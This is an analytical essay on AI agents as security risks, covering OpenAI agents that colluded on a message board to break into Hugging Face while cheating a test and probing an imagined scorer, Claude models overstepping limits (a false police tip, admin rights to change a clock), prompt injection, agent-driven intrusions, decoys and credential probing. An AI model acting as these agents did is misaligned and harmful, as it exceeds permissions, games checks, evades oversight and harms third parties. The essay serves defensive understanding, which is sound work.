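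On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype, which was something like a dismissal. When a company sacks a thief, the thief's colleagues hear about it and adjust their estimate of q. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped running well before 25 July, and the next model will learn nothing from the shutdown unless somebody includes it in the training.

The chance of detection did affect the agents, but this would not reassure a security team, because the agents were wrong about how they were being monitored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. By METR's account, they could have submitted those answers and scored full marks. They held back because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI was not running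 one.

An imaginary check kept the agents from cheating in the simplest way, but they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were hoping to find out how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. METR saw far less concern among the agents about people finding out. If a company tells its agents about a check, they may well also put their effort into passing it and give little thought to the rule behind it.

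Colleagues are a large part of q in a human office. Anyone who wants help with a theft has to ask for it, and each person they ask might tell the boss. A plot with 700 human members would normally be exposed within hours. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One had come across exposed credentials and reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that reporting them was not its task.

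Honest employees are a check on dishonest ones, but copies of one model vary much less than a company's employees do, so they are less of a check on one another. The copies were also reading one another's messages, which probably weakened that check further.

### Scruples that training puts in

That leaves m, the reluctance to do the thing at all. Agents have something that works like it, because developers train models to refuse some requests and to stay within instructions. One agent in the incident described the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. During the break-in, another agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and put the idea to the board. A third objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea.

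More often, the agents expressed scruples in their reasoning but carried on anyway. One noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts METR read strongly suggest that many of the agents regarded what they were doing as cheating. A few weeks earlier, in July, Forlini (2026) had suggested in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they might not have. Forlini also reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation, observed that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud, they ran it as a simulation, so they were careful not to damage the systems they had broken into.

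METR's counts are approximate. Its staff had six days on OpenAI's premises and more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of it. They found that its output tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it read about. OpenAI also chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. But these problems would mostly make the agents look better than they were.

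Training can lower m as well as raise it, because rewarding an agent for bypassing a restriction can teach it to do so again. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found an agent that had to give a post a particular timestamp through an interface that had no way to set one. The agent obtained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the training runs behind the prototype.

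The remaining terms, V and e, do little to reduce the risk. V need not be money. A file that no thief could sell is worth getting if it completes the agent's task, so nobody can tell which systems are at risk by asking what a criminal would pay for. And e is close to zero. A bored employee would have stopped after the first few dozen failures, but Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed.

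The law can still punish the people who deploy an agent. 이 (2026), a South Korean lawyer, argues in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that a company cannot excuse itself by saying it bought its AI from a famous supplier, and that disputes will depend on whether excessive permissions and weak control made the damage worse. This gives the company a reason to be careful when it sets up the agent's account, but it has no effect on the agent when, halfway through a task, it encounters a system it should leave alone.

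### The confused deputy

An agent can do an outsider's work without exceeding its permissions. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, on a commercial system shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

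That user had no permission to touch the billing file, but the compiler did. It was acting with both the system operator's authority and the user's, and had no way to determine which applied to which file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Nothing in it was broken, in that every permission check gave the correct answer.

Hardy's user could influence the compiler only by supplying a file name. An agent's orders and the documents it reads are both in ordinary language. For example, an agent summarising a document from a business partner might find a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent takes this for part of its job, the list leaves the company under a valid login. A successful login shows which account is acting, but not whether the company wanted the task done.

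An outsider can plant an instruction in a document such as an invoice with very little effort. People fall for planted instructions too, and phishing depends on this, but a human assistant who found one in an invoice would probably ask a colleague about it.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history and attributes it to North Koreans, who have little to fear from American or European prosecutors.

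According to Binance's first report, as summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The hackers got into two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and an advert containing malware, and later drained the money from a third engineer's computer. In between, on 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

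Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks this tool was the only new thing about the attack. He told the newspaper that the novelty is "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did." The rest was familiar, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. 이, writing the day before Binance published its report, had thought it very likely that the thieves used AI hacking tools, because they had got through some of the best defences in the business. If Segal is right, they could have succeeded without such tools, though they may still have used them.

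Segal sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he benefits somewhat when companies worry about fake interviews. He has nothing obvious to gain from his argument about the tool, and it fits the dates. The operation ran from June to the end of October, so it was not a machine-speed attack. The thieves had compromised engineers' computers by other means, and the over-broad permission may well have mattered more than the AI tool. The tool may have followed instructions that the thieves planted, as in Hardy's example, or they may have operated it through an engineer's account. Either way, they used the tool's access, which Binance had presumably granted so that engineers could work faster.

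The theft also shows how deterrence can work against the company. An engineer who suspects that last month's job interview was a trap can report it only by admitting that she used a company laptop to look for another job. The larger L is, the longer she is likely to keep quiet. Segal said he had no information that this happened at Binance. He proposes that companies promise in advance that nobody will suffer for reporting such an interview, which he says almost none have done.

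### How often agents overstep

Most misconduct by companies' own agents is much less dramatic than the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups one set of cases into four kinds. Anthropic's model Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer.

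In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip, which they marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but not to fill in forms. Staff rules have always had many gaps like this one, and companies have counted on employees to know without being told that they shouldn't do things like send the police a false tip.

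It is harder to say how often this happens, because the rate depends almost entirely on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests after being told they were in a simulation. Three came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found nothing else as serious. In a separate case, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations during tests by AISI, which had deliberately enabled internet access.

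| Where Claude models overstepped | Cases | Approximate rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's hacking tests, with internet access and no cyber safeguards | 9 of 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's hacking tests with possible internet access | 3 in 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wide search | 4 in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The last figure offers weak reassurance, because in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no outside system to break into. Anthropic looked further at only the 9.2 million that showed enough sign of internet access, and among those the rate is about one in 2.3 million. The first figure comes from a test that asked for hacking and made it possible. To judge its own agents, a company would need to count how often they meet an obstacle that they have a way around, and few are likely to have done so. Agents do seem to use such openings.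 In recent tests of unreleased models, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find models using various mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes.

Even a very low rate adds up. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of the model's responses in which it got around a restriction as less than 0.01%. Take a company with 500 agents that each produce 200 responses a day:

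500 × 200 × 0.0001 = 10

At the upper limit of that rate, the company has ten circumventions a day, or 3,650 a year. The chance of a day with none is (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, or about one in 22,000. The same summary reports unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, which at this volume could mean one every five days. Almost all of these incidents would be trivial, and the true rates may be well below the limits. But a company with 500 employees would be alarmed to learn that one of them was moving data without permission every week, even though it would know which employee to question.

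Models also differ in how often they act destructively. In one of Anthropic's tests of coding agents, Mythos Preview did so in 18–25% of cases and the older Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The testers had written the start of the model's work, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. But a manager who switches a few hundred agents to a cheaper model is replacing a whole workforce at once, possibly with a less careful one.

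The rate at which agents cheat in tests also doesn't measure how often they would attack a company. Cheating means breaking the rules of a task, and most ways of doing that harm nobody. OpenAI found that the great majority of cheating in its training runs consisted of finding the answer on a public website or in the code's history. Test designers also tempt the agent on purpose, so a model that cheated in, say, 4% of test runs would not necessarily misbehave in 4% of its real tasks. Some constructed tests don't measure bad behaviour. In one reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claude kept raising a safety concern after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop, which is insubordination that many people would want from an employee.

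Still, the attack on Hugging Face began as cheating by agents that were trying to pass a test and had concluded that what they needed was on another company's servers. Mistaking the situation for a game may not fully explain such behaviour. When Anthropic edited one of its transcripts to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of harm and took offensive actions anyway. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that the models sometimes tried to stop the task.

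An agent that is reconciling invoices has no instruction to attack anything. But on a network where half the services have no login page, it can reach the payroll files without an attack, and if nobody has told it that payroll is off limits, opening them may not count as overstepping.

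## Obscurity when an agent can read and map everything it reaches

Obscurity still protects payroll files that have no login page, because most employees don't know where the files are. Relying mainly on this protection is called security through obscurity.

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed the opposite rule for military ciphers, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs wanted the secret to be something small that its owner could replace. An administrator can change a leaked password in a minute, but a company can't rearrange all of its 2,000 systems after an intruder learns how they are arranged, so that knowledge stays useful for years.

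### What nobody expected a stranger to read

Most obscurity inside companies is accidental. A finance team builds a reporting page and gives the address to the six people who need it. No menu links to the page, so it becomes an unlisted service. Developers write an API for one program to call and never document it, since they know how it works. They may also leave out checks that the calling program already makes.

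Test systems become obscure when people forget them. Somebody copies a working system, often with real customer data, to try out a change, and the copy is still running years after the project ended. It has no owner, so nobody updates it.

Programmers also leave passwords in source code. A program has to log in to its database, and the quickest way to set this up is to write the password into the code, planning to move it later. By Kerckhoffs's standard this is the oddest of these habits, because the company has a proper key that it could keep secret and replace, but stores it where it is safe only as long as nobody bothers to look.

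Obscurity kept internal systems and passwords fairly safe because learning an unfamiliar network meant days of reading. If a company's wiki, code and configuration files came to five million words, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 42 working days to read them. Intruders read a small part and guessed the rest. They could search for "password", but in a large company that returns thousands of results. Most of the passwords it finds have expired or were made up as examples, and an intruder still had to work out what each of the rest opened. Few people would do this for a system that probably held nothing worth selling.

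A hundred agents that each read 5,000 words a minute (an assumed figure) would get through the five million words in ten minutes. Unlike a keyword search, they would also understand much of what they read. One agent might learn from the wiki that a server called Heron holds the invoices, while another finds a password for Heron in a program nobody has opened since 2019. Neither fact is much use without the other. If the agents write their findings into shared notes, any of them can immediately connect the two.

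Companies do some of this mapping themselves. An agent that answers staff questions has to search the wiki and the code to be useful, so it may be able to find more systems than any employee knows about. If it tries to get around an obstacle or follows a planted instruction, obscurity won't protect those systems.

### The ten-hour intrusion

In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) at Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion in which agents did this kind of reading for an extortionist. Unit 42 had helped the victim respond.

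The attacker got in through a public web service. One agent then mapped the many small services that made up the company's internal systems. Other agents read the source code repositories and collected tokens and passwords that programmers had left in them. The attacker used some of the tokens to get into the company's secrets manager, a system that stores credentials safely so that programmers don't have to leave them in code, and took the main administrator credentials from it.

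The attacker used those credentials to reach the build systems and the cloud accounts, but a rule about approving code changes stopped an attempt to plant backdoors. The attacker also took over the victim's AI services and used them for later stages of the attack, at the victim's expense.

The intrusion took less than ten hours. Cruz and colleagues say a comparable coordinated effort by several teams of professional testers would normally take around two weeks. That makes the agents more than 33 times as fast in calendar time, or at least eight times as fast if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days. The agents used more than 50 known techniques and needed no new zero-day.

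At the attacker's direction, the agents also left behind an 80-page audit of the company's security, which listed dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. Unit 42 has not published any of the text, so its quality is hard to judge. But an accurate audit would do lasting damage to the company's obscurity, because anyone with a copy could learn about these weaknesses without having to read through the company's systems.

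News reports made the case sound both worse and more automatic than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, compared the first version of Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* with the corrected version. The first version called the case a ransomware attack, which would mean that the attacker had encrypted the victim's files. A day later, Unit 42 corrected this to an intrusion followed by a demand for money. It also changed the attacker's entry point from "a public API endpoint" to a publicly accessible web service. Several news outlets kept the original wording.

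Cornelißen also points out that a diagram in the report shows a person in charge, who set the goals, judged which routes looked promising and restarted blocked tasks. Under this person were five types of agent. One type sorted the code and credentials the others brought back and worked out what each gave access to. In eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls the attack a "human-directed intrusion".

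The attacker told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that the attack had used the most advanced AI models and software built for running attacks with them. An extortionist gains by seeming unstoppable, so the attacker had a reason to exaggerate. But Cruz and colleagues also observed traces of AI use themselves, including parallel requests to several AI models, structured files for passing information between agents, and scripts that they are highly confident a model wrote. AI was therefore very probably involved, and Cornelißen goes slightly too far in concluding that the attribution to AI rests on the attacker's word and not on forensic evidence. However, the report doesn't name a model, and nobody outside the case can check which models the attacker used or how much they did without help.

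The ten hours and the two weeks are Unit 42's figures. The report gives no times for individual steps, and Palo Alto Networks sells defences against this kind of attack, including one the report recommends in its last line. A vendor might well choose a high estimate of how long people would take. Even if people would really have taken one week, the company would have had far less time than it was used to.

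Unit 42 has since found similar behaviour in other campaigns, where agents carried out intrusions with standard tools (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*). *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 counted more than ten such campaigns between July and September. In one, an agent ran about 800 different commands and mapped the victim's cloud, website and databases in 140 minutes of activity over two days.

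That averages one new command every ten or eleven seconds. With a person in control, the median gap was 23.9 seconds, so a single agent seems to have been only about twice as fast, though this compares an average with a median. Most of the difference between two weeks and ten hours probably comes from running several agents at once and never having to stop and study the results.

### How minor weaknesses join up

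Companies usually judge weaknesses one at a time. The four in this invented example all look harmless:

| Weakness | Why the company accepted it | What it leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An old wiki page lists retired test systems | The page contains no secrets | A test system that is still running |
| The test system has no login page | Its data is made up | Its settings |
| The settings include a password | Nobody uses the test system any more | The backup store |
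| The password opens every backup | Only one program is supposed to have it | A copy of the customer database |

Together they make a path from a wiki page to the customer database:

wiki page → test system → password → backup store → customer database

Each decision to accept a weakness was defensible on its own, since the test data and the wiki page are both worthless. But the company mistakenly asked only what each weakness exposed, not what it led to, which takes much more work to answer. A company with 40 accepted weaknesses has 40 decisions to review, but there are 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 ways to put three of them in order. Nearly all of these lead nowhere, and no employee will check them. An agent doesn't have to check them all either, since it can follow whatever each new finding opens up, and it can keep going after many dead ends.

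Sakshi Grover, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told CSO Online that each of the victim's platforms in the Unit 42 case may have had its own controls, but "the relationships between them created the exploitable path" (quoted by eSecurity Planet). Such gaps are common. Palo Alto Networks' *Reducing ransomware risk* reports that configuration mistakes or gaps in security coverage materially helped the intruder in more than 90% of the incidents it covers.

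The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a single program, where several minor flaws can add up to a working attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it was most concerned that the model could not only find complex flaws but also combine the pieces into a complete attack.

Defenders do have one advantage, because removing any step breaks the path. The company in the example could break it by deleting the password. But the company has to know the path exists before it can choose the easiest step to remove, and there may be other paths.

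### What secrecy still buys

Agents make mistakes when they explore, and an unfamiliar system gives them more chances to do so. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small imitation records service with a real access key left in a careless place and told agents to export the records. In one session the agent found the key almost as intended, but the records stayed protected because it didn't know the right address and kept trying wrong ones until its three minutes ran out. In a later run with several agents, all 90 requests for the records went to an address that didn't exist.

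These were small models that run on an ordinary computer, and the strongest models would probably have done better. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that even Mythos should be weakest on software unlike anything in its training data, such as regional banking systems and the programs inside medical devices. In-house company tools also belong in this group. The argument dates from April 2026, and newer models may handle such software better. It also makes an exception for attackers who know the field and can guide the model. Inside a company, the model may get some of that guidance from the wiki, which often explains the in-house tools to new employees.

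Some organisations have responded to AI by making more of their code secret. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026, citing the threat from models like Mythos, according to OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026). NHS England, which runs England's health service, soon made private code the default because AI models can now read and reason about code on a large scale, according to its instruction quoted in *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your open source repos* (2026). Teams had until 11 May to ask for an exemption.

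Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, report that the order covered several hundred repositories. They object that NHS England published no account of the threat and no evidence that closing the code deprived attackers of any real advantage. They were writing for the Open Source Security Foundation, which favours open code, but the British government took a similar position within days. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, requires anyone who wants to close code to name the attacker, explain what publication would add, and describe a realistic path to harm. Under the guidance, fast repairs are essential whether the code is open or closed.

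The government's position seems stronger. Making code private keeps strangers from searching it for flaws, which helps while a company is repairing them. But other people have probably already copied code that was public for years. Private code also stops being secret once an intruder gets into one account that can read it. In the Unit 42 case, the attacker was already inside by the time the agents read the repositories, so keeping them private didn't help the victim.

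### Decoys

A company can also plant decoys for intruders on its network. A honeypot is a fake system, and a canary credential is a fake password or key that opens nothing but raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Staff have no reason to use either, so a single use is strong evidence of an intruder.

Decoys work best against thorough searchers. Suppose a network has 500 interesting-looking files, ten of which are fakes that raise an alarm when opened. A cautious person who opens five files at random has about a 10% chance of hitting a fake. An agent that opens 100 has about a 90% chance, and an agent that reads everything is certain to set off the alarm.

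Researchers have only recently tested how AI agents respond to bait. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models the kind of text an intruder collects, such as file listings and server replies, and asked them what they would attack. The models chose the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study.

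The models often recognised the traps, but when a model wrote in its reasoning that something looked like bait, it still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion about 98% of the traps and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick suspected only 10% and fell for 68%. Spotting a trap made almost no difference, perhaps partly because choosing an answer in a questionnaire has no consequences. A real attacker whose agent gets thrown off the network would have a reason to instruct it to be careful.

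Decoys can also distract human attackers from the real weaknesses. In the earlier human study, decoys cut attacks on real targets by 22%, but Prinos and colleagues found no significant reduction for the models. An agent can attack the decoy and the real target together, so it has less need to choose between them.

Ghifiardi's first agents ignored the decoys. In both sessions that included them, the agent took the carelessly placed real key beside them and had the records after six requests. Two sessions are too few to give a rate, but the result is compatible with Horizon3.ai's, because a model that has to comment on every item in a list will look at the decoys, while an agent that has already found what it needs can stop searching.

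Ghifiardi then ran a larger experiment, with 60 sessions and a different model. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions where the real key was still exposed. It never succeeded in the 20 where Ghifiardi had removed the key, or in the 20 where a fake had replaced it. Removing the real key was therefore enough to prevent the export. The fake key added an alarm, and in 19 of its 20 sessions the agent used the key and lost access. Ghifiardi had told the agents where to look, so the experiment shows how agents treat bait placed directly in their path, but not how often they would come across it.

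More elaborate deception may do more than raise an alarm. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed hiding real systems behind misleading information and trapping agents in loops. AgentSnare leads agents to an imitation machine. Its developers reported in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) that no attack on the real targets succeeded in 15 test tasks, each attempted three times.

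Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran the largest of these tests with live agents. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) covers 773 runs by seven models in a cloud environment with real weaknesses. With only standard decoys, the agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, so these decoys again prevented almost nothing. When Tracebit added nine kinds of deception at once, the agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs.

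One of the nine was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. When it was used alone, four of the models succeeded in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, even though real weaknesses were still open to them.

But eight of the 13 successes under full deception came from OpenAI's Astra, which got through in eight of its ten runs. The deception slowed Astra from an average of 9 minutes a run to 81 and raised its cost from $5.55 to $21.77. More than an hour of extra time could be very useful to a company, but only if it has noticed the intruder. The extra $16 will hardly deter an attacker who wants the company's designs.

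*Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an attack agent recognised common honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included a list of clues, compared with 19% without the list. In *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers*, Tracebit expects agents to get better at noticing old decoys that don't match their surroundings.

Kerckhoffs's principle helps predict which decoys will last. An attacker may know that a company uses canary credentials and still be unable to tell which credentials are the canaries. The company can also replace them at any time, so they work much like a key. But the fake report depends on the attacker not knowing the trick. Tracebit expects its research to end up in the training data of future models, which would probably make the trick less effective.

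Decoys can also catch a company's own agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, used that instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi counts this as a false alarm, though many companies would want to know that their agent was picking up credentials nobody had given it. The alarm alone can't show whether the agent belongs to an intruder, so Ghifiardi recommends a response that the company can easily undo, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiments.

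## Guessed, leaked and stolen credentials

Decoy keys work because agents try the keys they find, and most keys that companies leave exposed are real. Credential probing means testing whether guessed, leaked or stolen credentials work, and on which systems. It is one of the oldest ways into a network, and the most common defence is to count failed attempts.

### Guessing, reusing and finding

An attacker who knows nothing about an employee has to guess the password she uses to log in to her company's systems. The attacker usually starts with the most common passwords, and nearly every guess fails.

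If she also used that password at an online shop, and thieves stole it from the shop, the attacker can try it at her company. This takes one attempt, however strong the password is, because the attacker already has it.

Attackers may also find working keys in the source code, configuration files and error logs where programmers leave them. Programs use these keys to identify themselves to one another, and a key works for anyone who has a copy. The keys are too long and random for anyone to guess. One format used on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has 40 characters with 16 possible values each, or about 10^48 combinations.

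Companies mostly rely on four controls: lockouts after repeated failures, rate limits, a second factor, and expiry, which makes a credential stop working after a set time. Lockouts and rate limits work well against guessing but do very little against a stolen password that works the first time. A second factor helps even if the attacker has the right password, though programs that log in seldom have one. Expiry limits the damage only if the attacker is slow to use the stolen credential.

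### What a limit on each account does

Passwords don't have to be very strong if the system soon stops accepting guesses. Florêncio, Herley and Coskun, in *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?*, found that about 20 bits of strength are enough to make guessing a single account's password unrealistic under something like a "three strikes" rule. Twenty bits means 2^20, or roughly a million, equally likely passwords, so three guesses have about a 1 in 350,000 chance of success. They also pointed out that strong passwords do nothing against phishing or against malware that records what people type.

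An attacker who steals a company's stored passwords, which are normally scrambled, can guess them offline on his own computers, where no lockout applies. Companies have often used this danger to justify strict password rules. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, concluded that offline attacks happen in far fewer circumstances than people believe, and in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time. Their *Pushing on String* describes a "don't care" region, where a password is strong enough to survive online guessing but too weak to survive offline guessing. Extra strength within that region adds almost no protection. Companies with strict rules about which characters a password must contain seemed to fare no better than those without them.

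American government guidance has moved the same way. SP 800-63B, the part of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) that covers logging in, forbids rules that require a mix of character types or periodic password changes. It does require a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of that standard, allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts to enter an account's password before the system must disable that password. Organisations may set a lower limit. NIST chose 100 partly because that many guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

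The standard also requires systems to check each new password against a blocklist of common and leaked ones. NIST advises making the list long enough to cover the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit on failed attempts, and says a much longer list adds little security.

These limits protect any one account very well, but an administrator has to protect all of them. Suppose a company has 20,000 accounts and allows ten failed logins a day on each:

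10 × 20,000 = 200,000

If every employee had a random 20-bit password, an attacker making ten guesses a day at one account would need about 287 years to try every possibility. Across the whole company, however, the attacker could make 200,000 wrong guesses a day without exceeding the limit on any account. At that rate, the expected number of correct guesses is 200,000 / 1,048,576, or about 0.19 a day, which is roughly one account every five days. People choose passwords that are easier to guess than random ones, so the real rate would probably be higher.

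The company therefore also has to watch the total number of failed logins across all accounts. If each of the 20,000 employees mistypes a password once every ten days, a normal day has 2,000 failures. A day with 200,000 would be hard to miss on a company-wide chart, but each individual account would still look normal. To get that total, the company has to collect failures from every system that accepts a password, including internal systems that keep their own logs or none. Simply lowering the limit on each account would lock out more real staff.

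Mass password guessing doesn't require AI, because a short script can work through a list of common passwords. The arithmetic is the same when an agent makes the guesses, so a company that already watches both counts has little new to fear from agents that guess.

### What agents add

Agents make more difference with credentials that somebody has written down. Ordinary scanning programs recognise a credential by its format, which works well for some keys and badly for others. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, ran such a program over about 10 million websites. Keys for the messaging service Telegram have a distinctive format, and 85% of the apparent Telegram keys worked. The program also reported 1.9 million apparent GitHub keys, but only 119 of them worked, or about one in 16,000. Most of the rest were long strings of characters that websites use for ordinary purposes.

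Passwords have no fixed format. If an engineer writes to a colleague that the reporting server has the same password as the old server but with the new year at the end, a pattern search won't find the password. An agent can understand the message and look for the old password. Carlini and colleagues found that a small, cheap model was already good at picking passwords out of emails in 2025.

Many credentials are in text like this. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) that about 28% of the incidents it studied came only from collaboration and productivity tools, not from code repositories. Of the critical credentials, 46% were passwords, private keys and others with no standard format, so ordinary software could not check whether they worked.

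An attacker who finds a password also has to work out what it opens. With 300 credentials and 200 internal services, there are 60,000 possible pairs, and a script with no information about the company can't rank them by likelihood. An agent can read the file around the password, the wiki page about the server and the names of the server's users, then try the most likely service first. After logging in, it can also read the service's contents and judge whether they are useful.

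Several agents can do this for different services at once. For the big commercial providers, agents add little to what scripts already do. Demir and colleagues used ordinary software to check keys for 14 providers, sending harmless requests that only tested whether each key was valid. Agents have a larger advantage on services a company built itself, because nobody has written a checking program for them.

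### The six-hour campaign

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a campaign that used agents to collect credentials in bulk. The attacker, who was probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and took thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the agents dealt with technical problems as they arose, without an operator.

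Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the average was more than five credentials a minute over a period that included the planning and building. Neither account specifies how many companies were affected, how many of the credentials worked or what the attacker did with them. A script could have done much of the collecting. As in the PaperCut campaign, most of the time the agents saved was probably in preparation and repairs.

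A person also started the campaign and supplied the instructions. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. That may be out of date, since Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its November update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

Six hours matters to defenders mainly because companies replace exposed credentials slowly. A security team that had replaced every exposed key a day after such a campaign began would be unusually quick, but the attacker would already have had the keys for at least 18 hours.

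### Keys left in public

OpenAI's agents found many of the credentials they used against Hugging Face on the open internet. OpenAI traces this back to 13 May, two months before the break-in, when an agent that needed a missing file used a Hugging Face user token that somebody had exposed publicly. On 26 May other agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. On 10 July an agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the agents' message board, where other agents could read and use them.

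Hugging Face's users exposed these tokens, so no password rule for its own staff would have prevented this. The agents didn't have to guess anything or get around a lockout, because the tokens were valid.

Tokens like these are common. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, which it says is 34% more than the year before. It also found that commits written with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate.

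*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns against reading such figures as a census. They depend on what the detector looks for and how it treats duplicates, and finding a secret doesn't prove that it worked or that anyone misused it. GitGuardian, for example, originally counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but its newer chart shows 21 million for that year. Measured against the original count, the increase in 2025 was only about 20%.

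The figures for how long leaked secrets keep working are more reliable, because GitGuardian retested the same secrets. Of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later. Fewer than one in ten of the credentials that worked in January 2025 stopped working during that year, although all of them had been public for years.

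Demir and colleagues, who had no scanning product to sell, also found that keys stayed exposed for a long time on websites. The 1,748 working keys they identified had been exposed for 12 months on average, and some for five years. The true number is certainly higher, because they tested keys for only 14 of the 557 credential types they found. Build systems added many of the keys while assembling the finished pages, so a company that scanned only its source code would have missed them.

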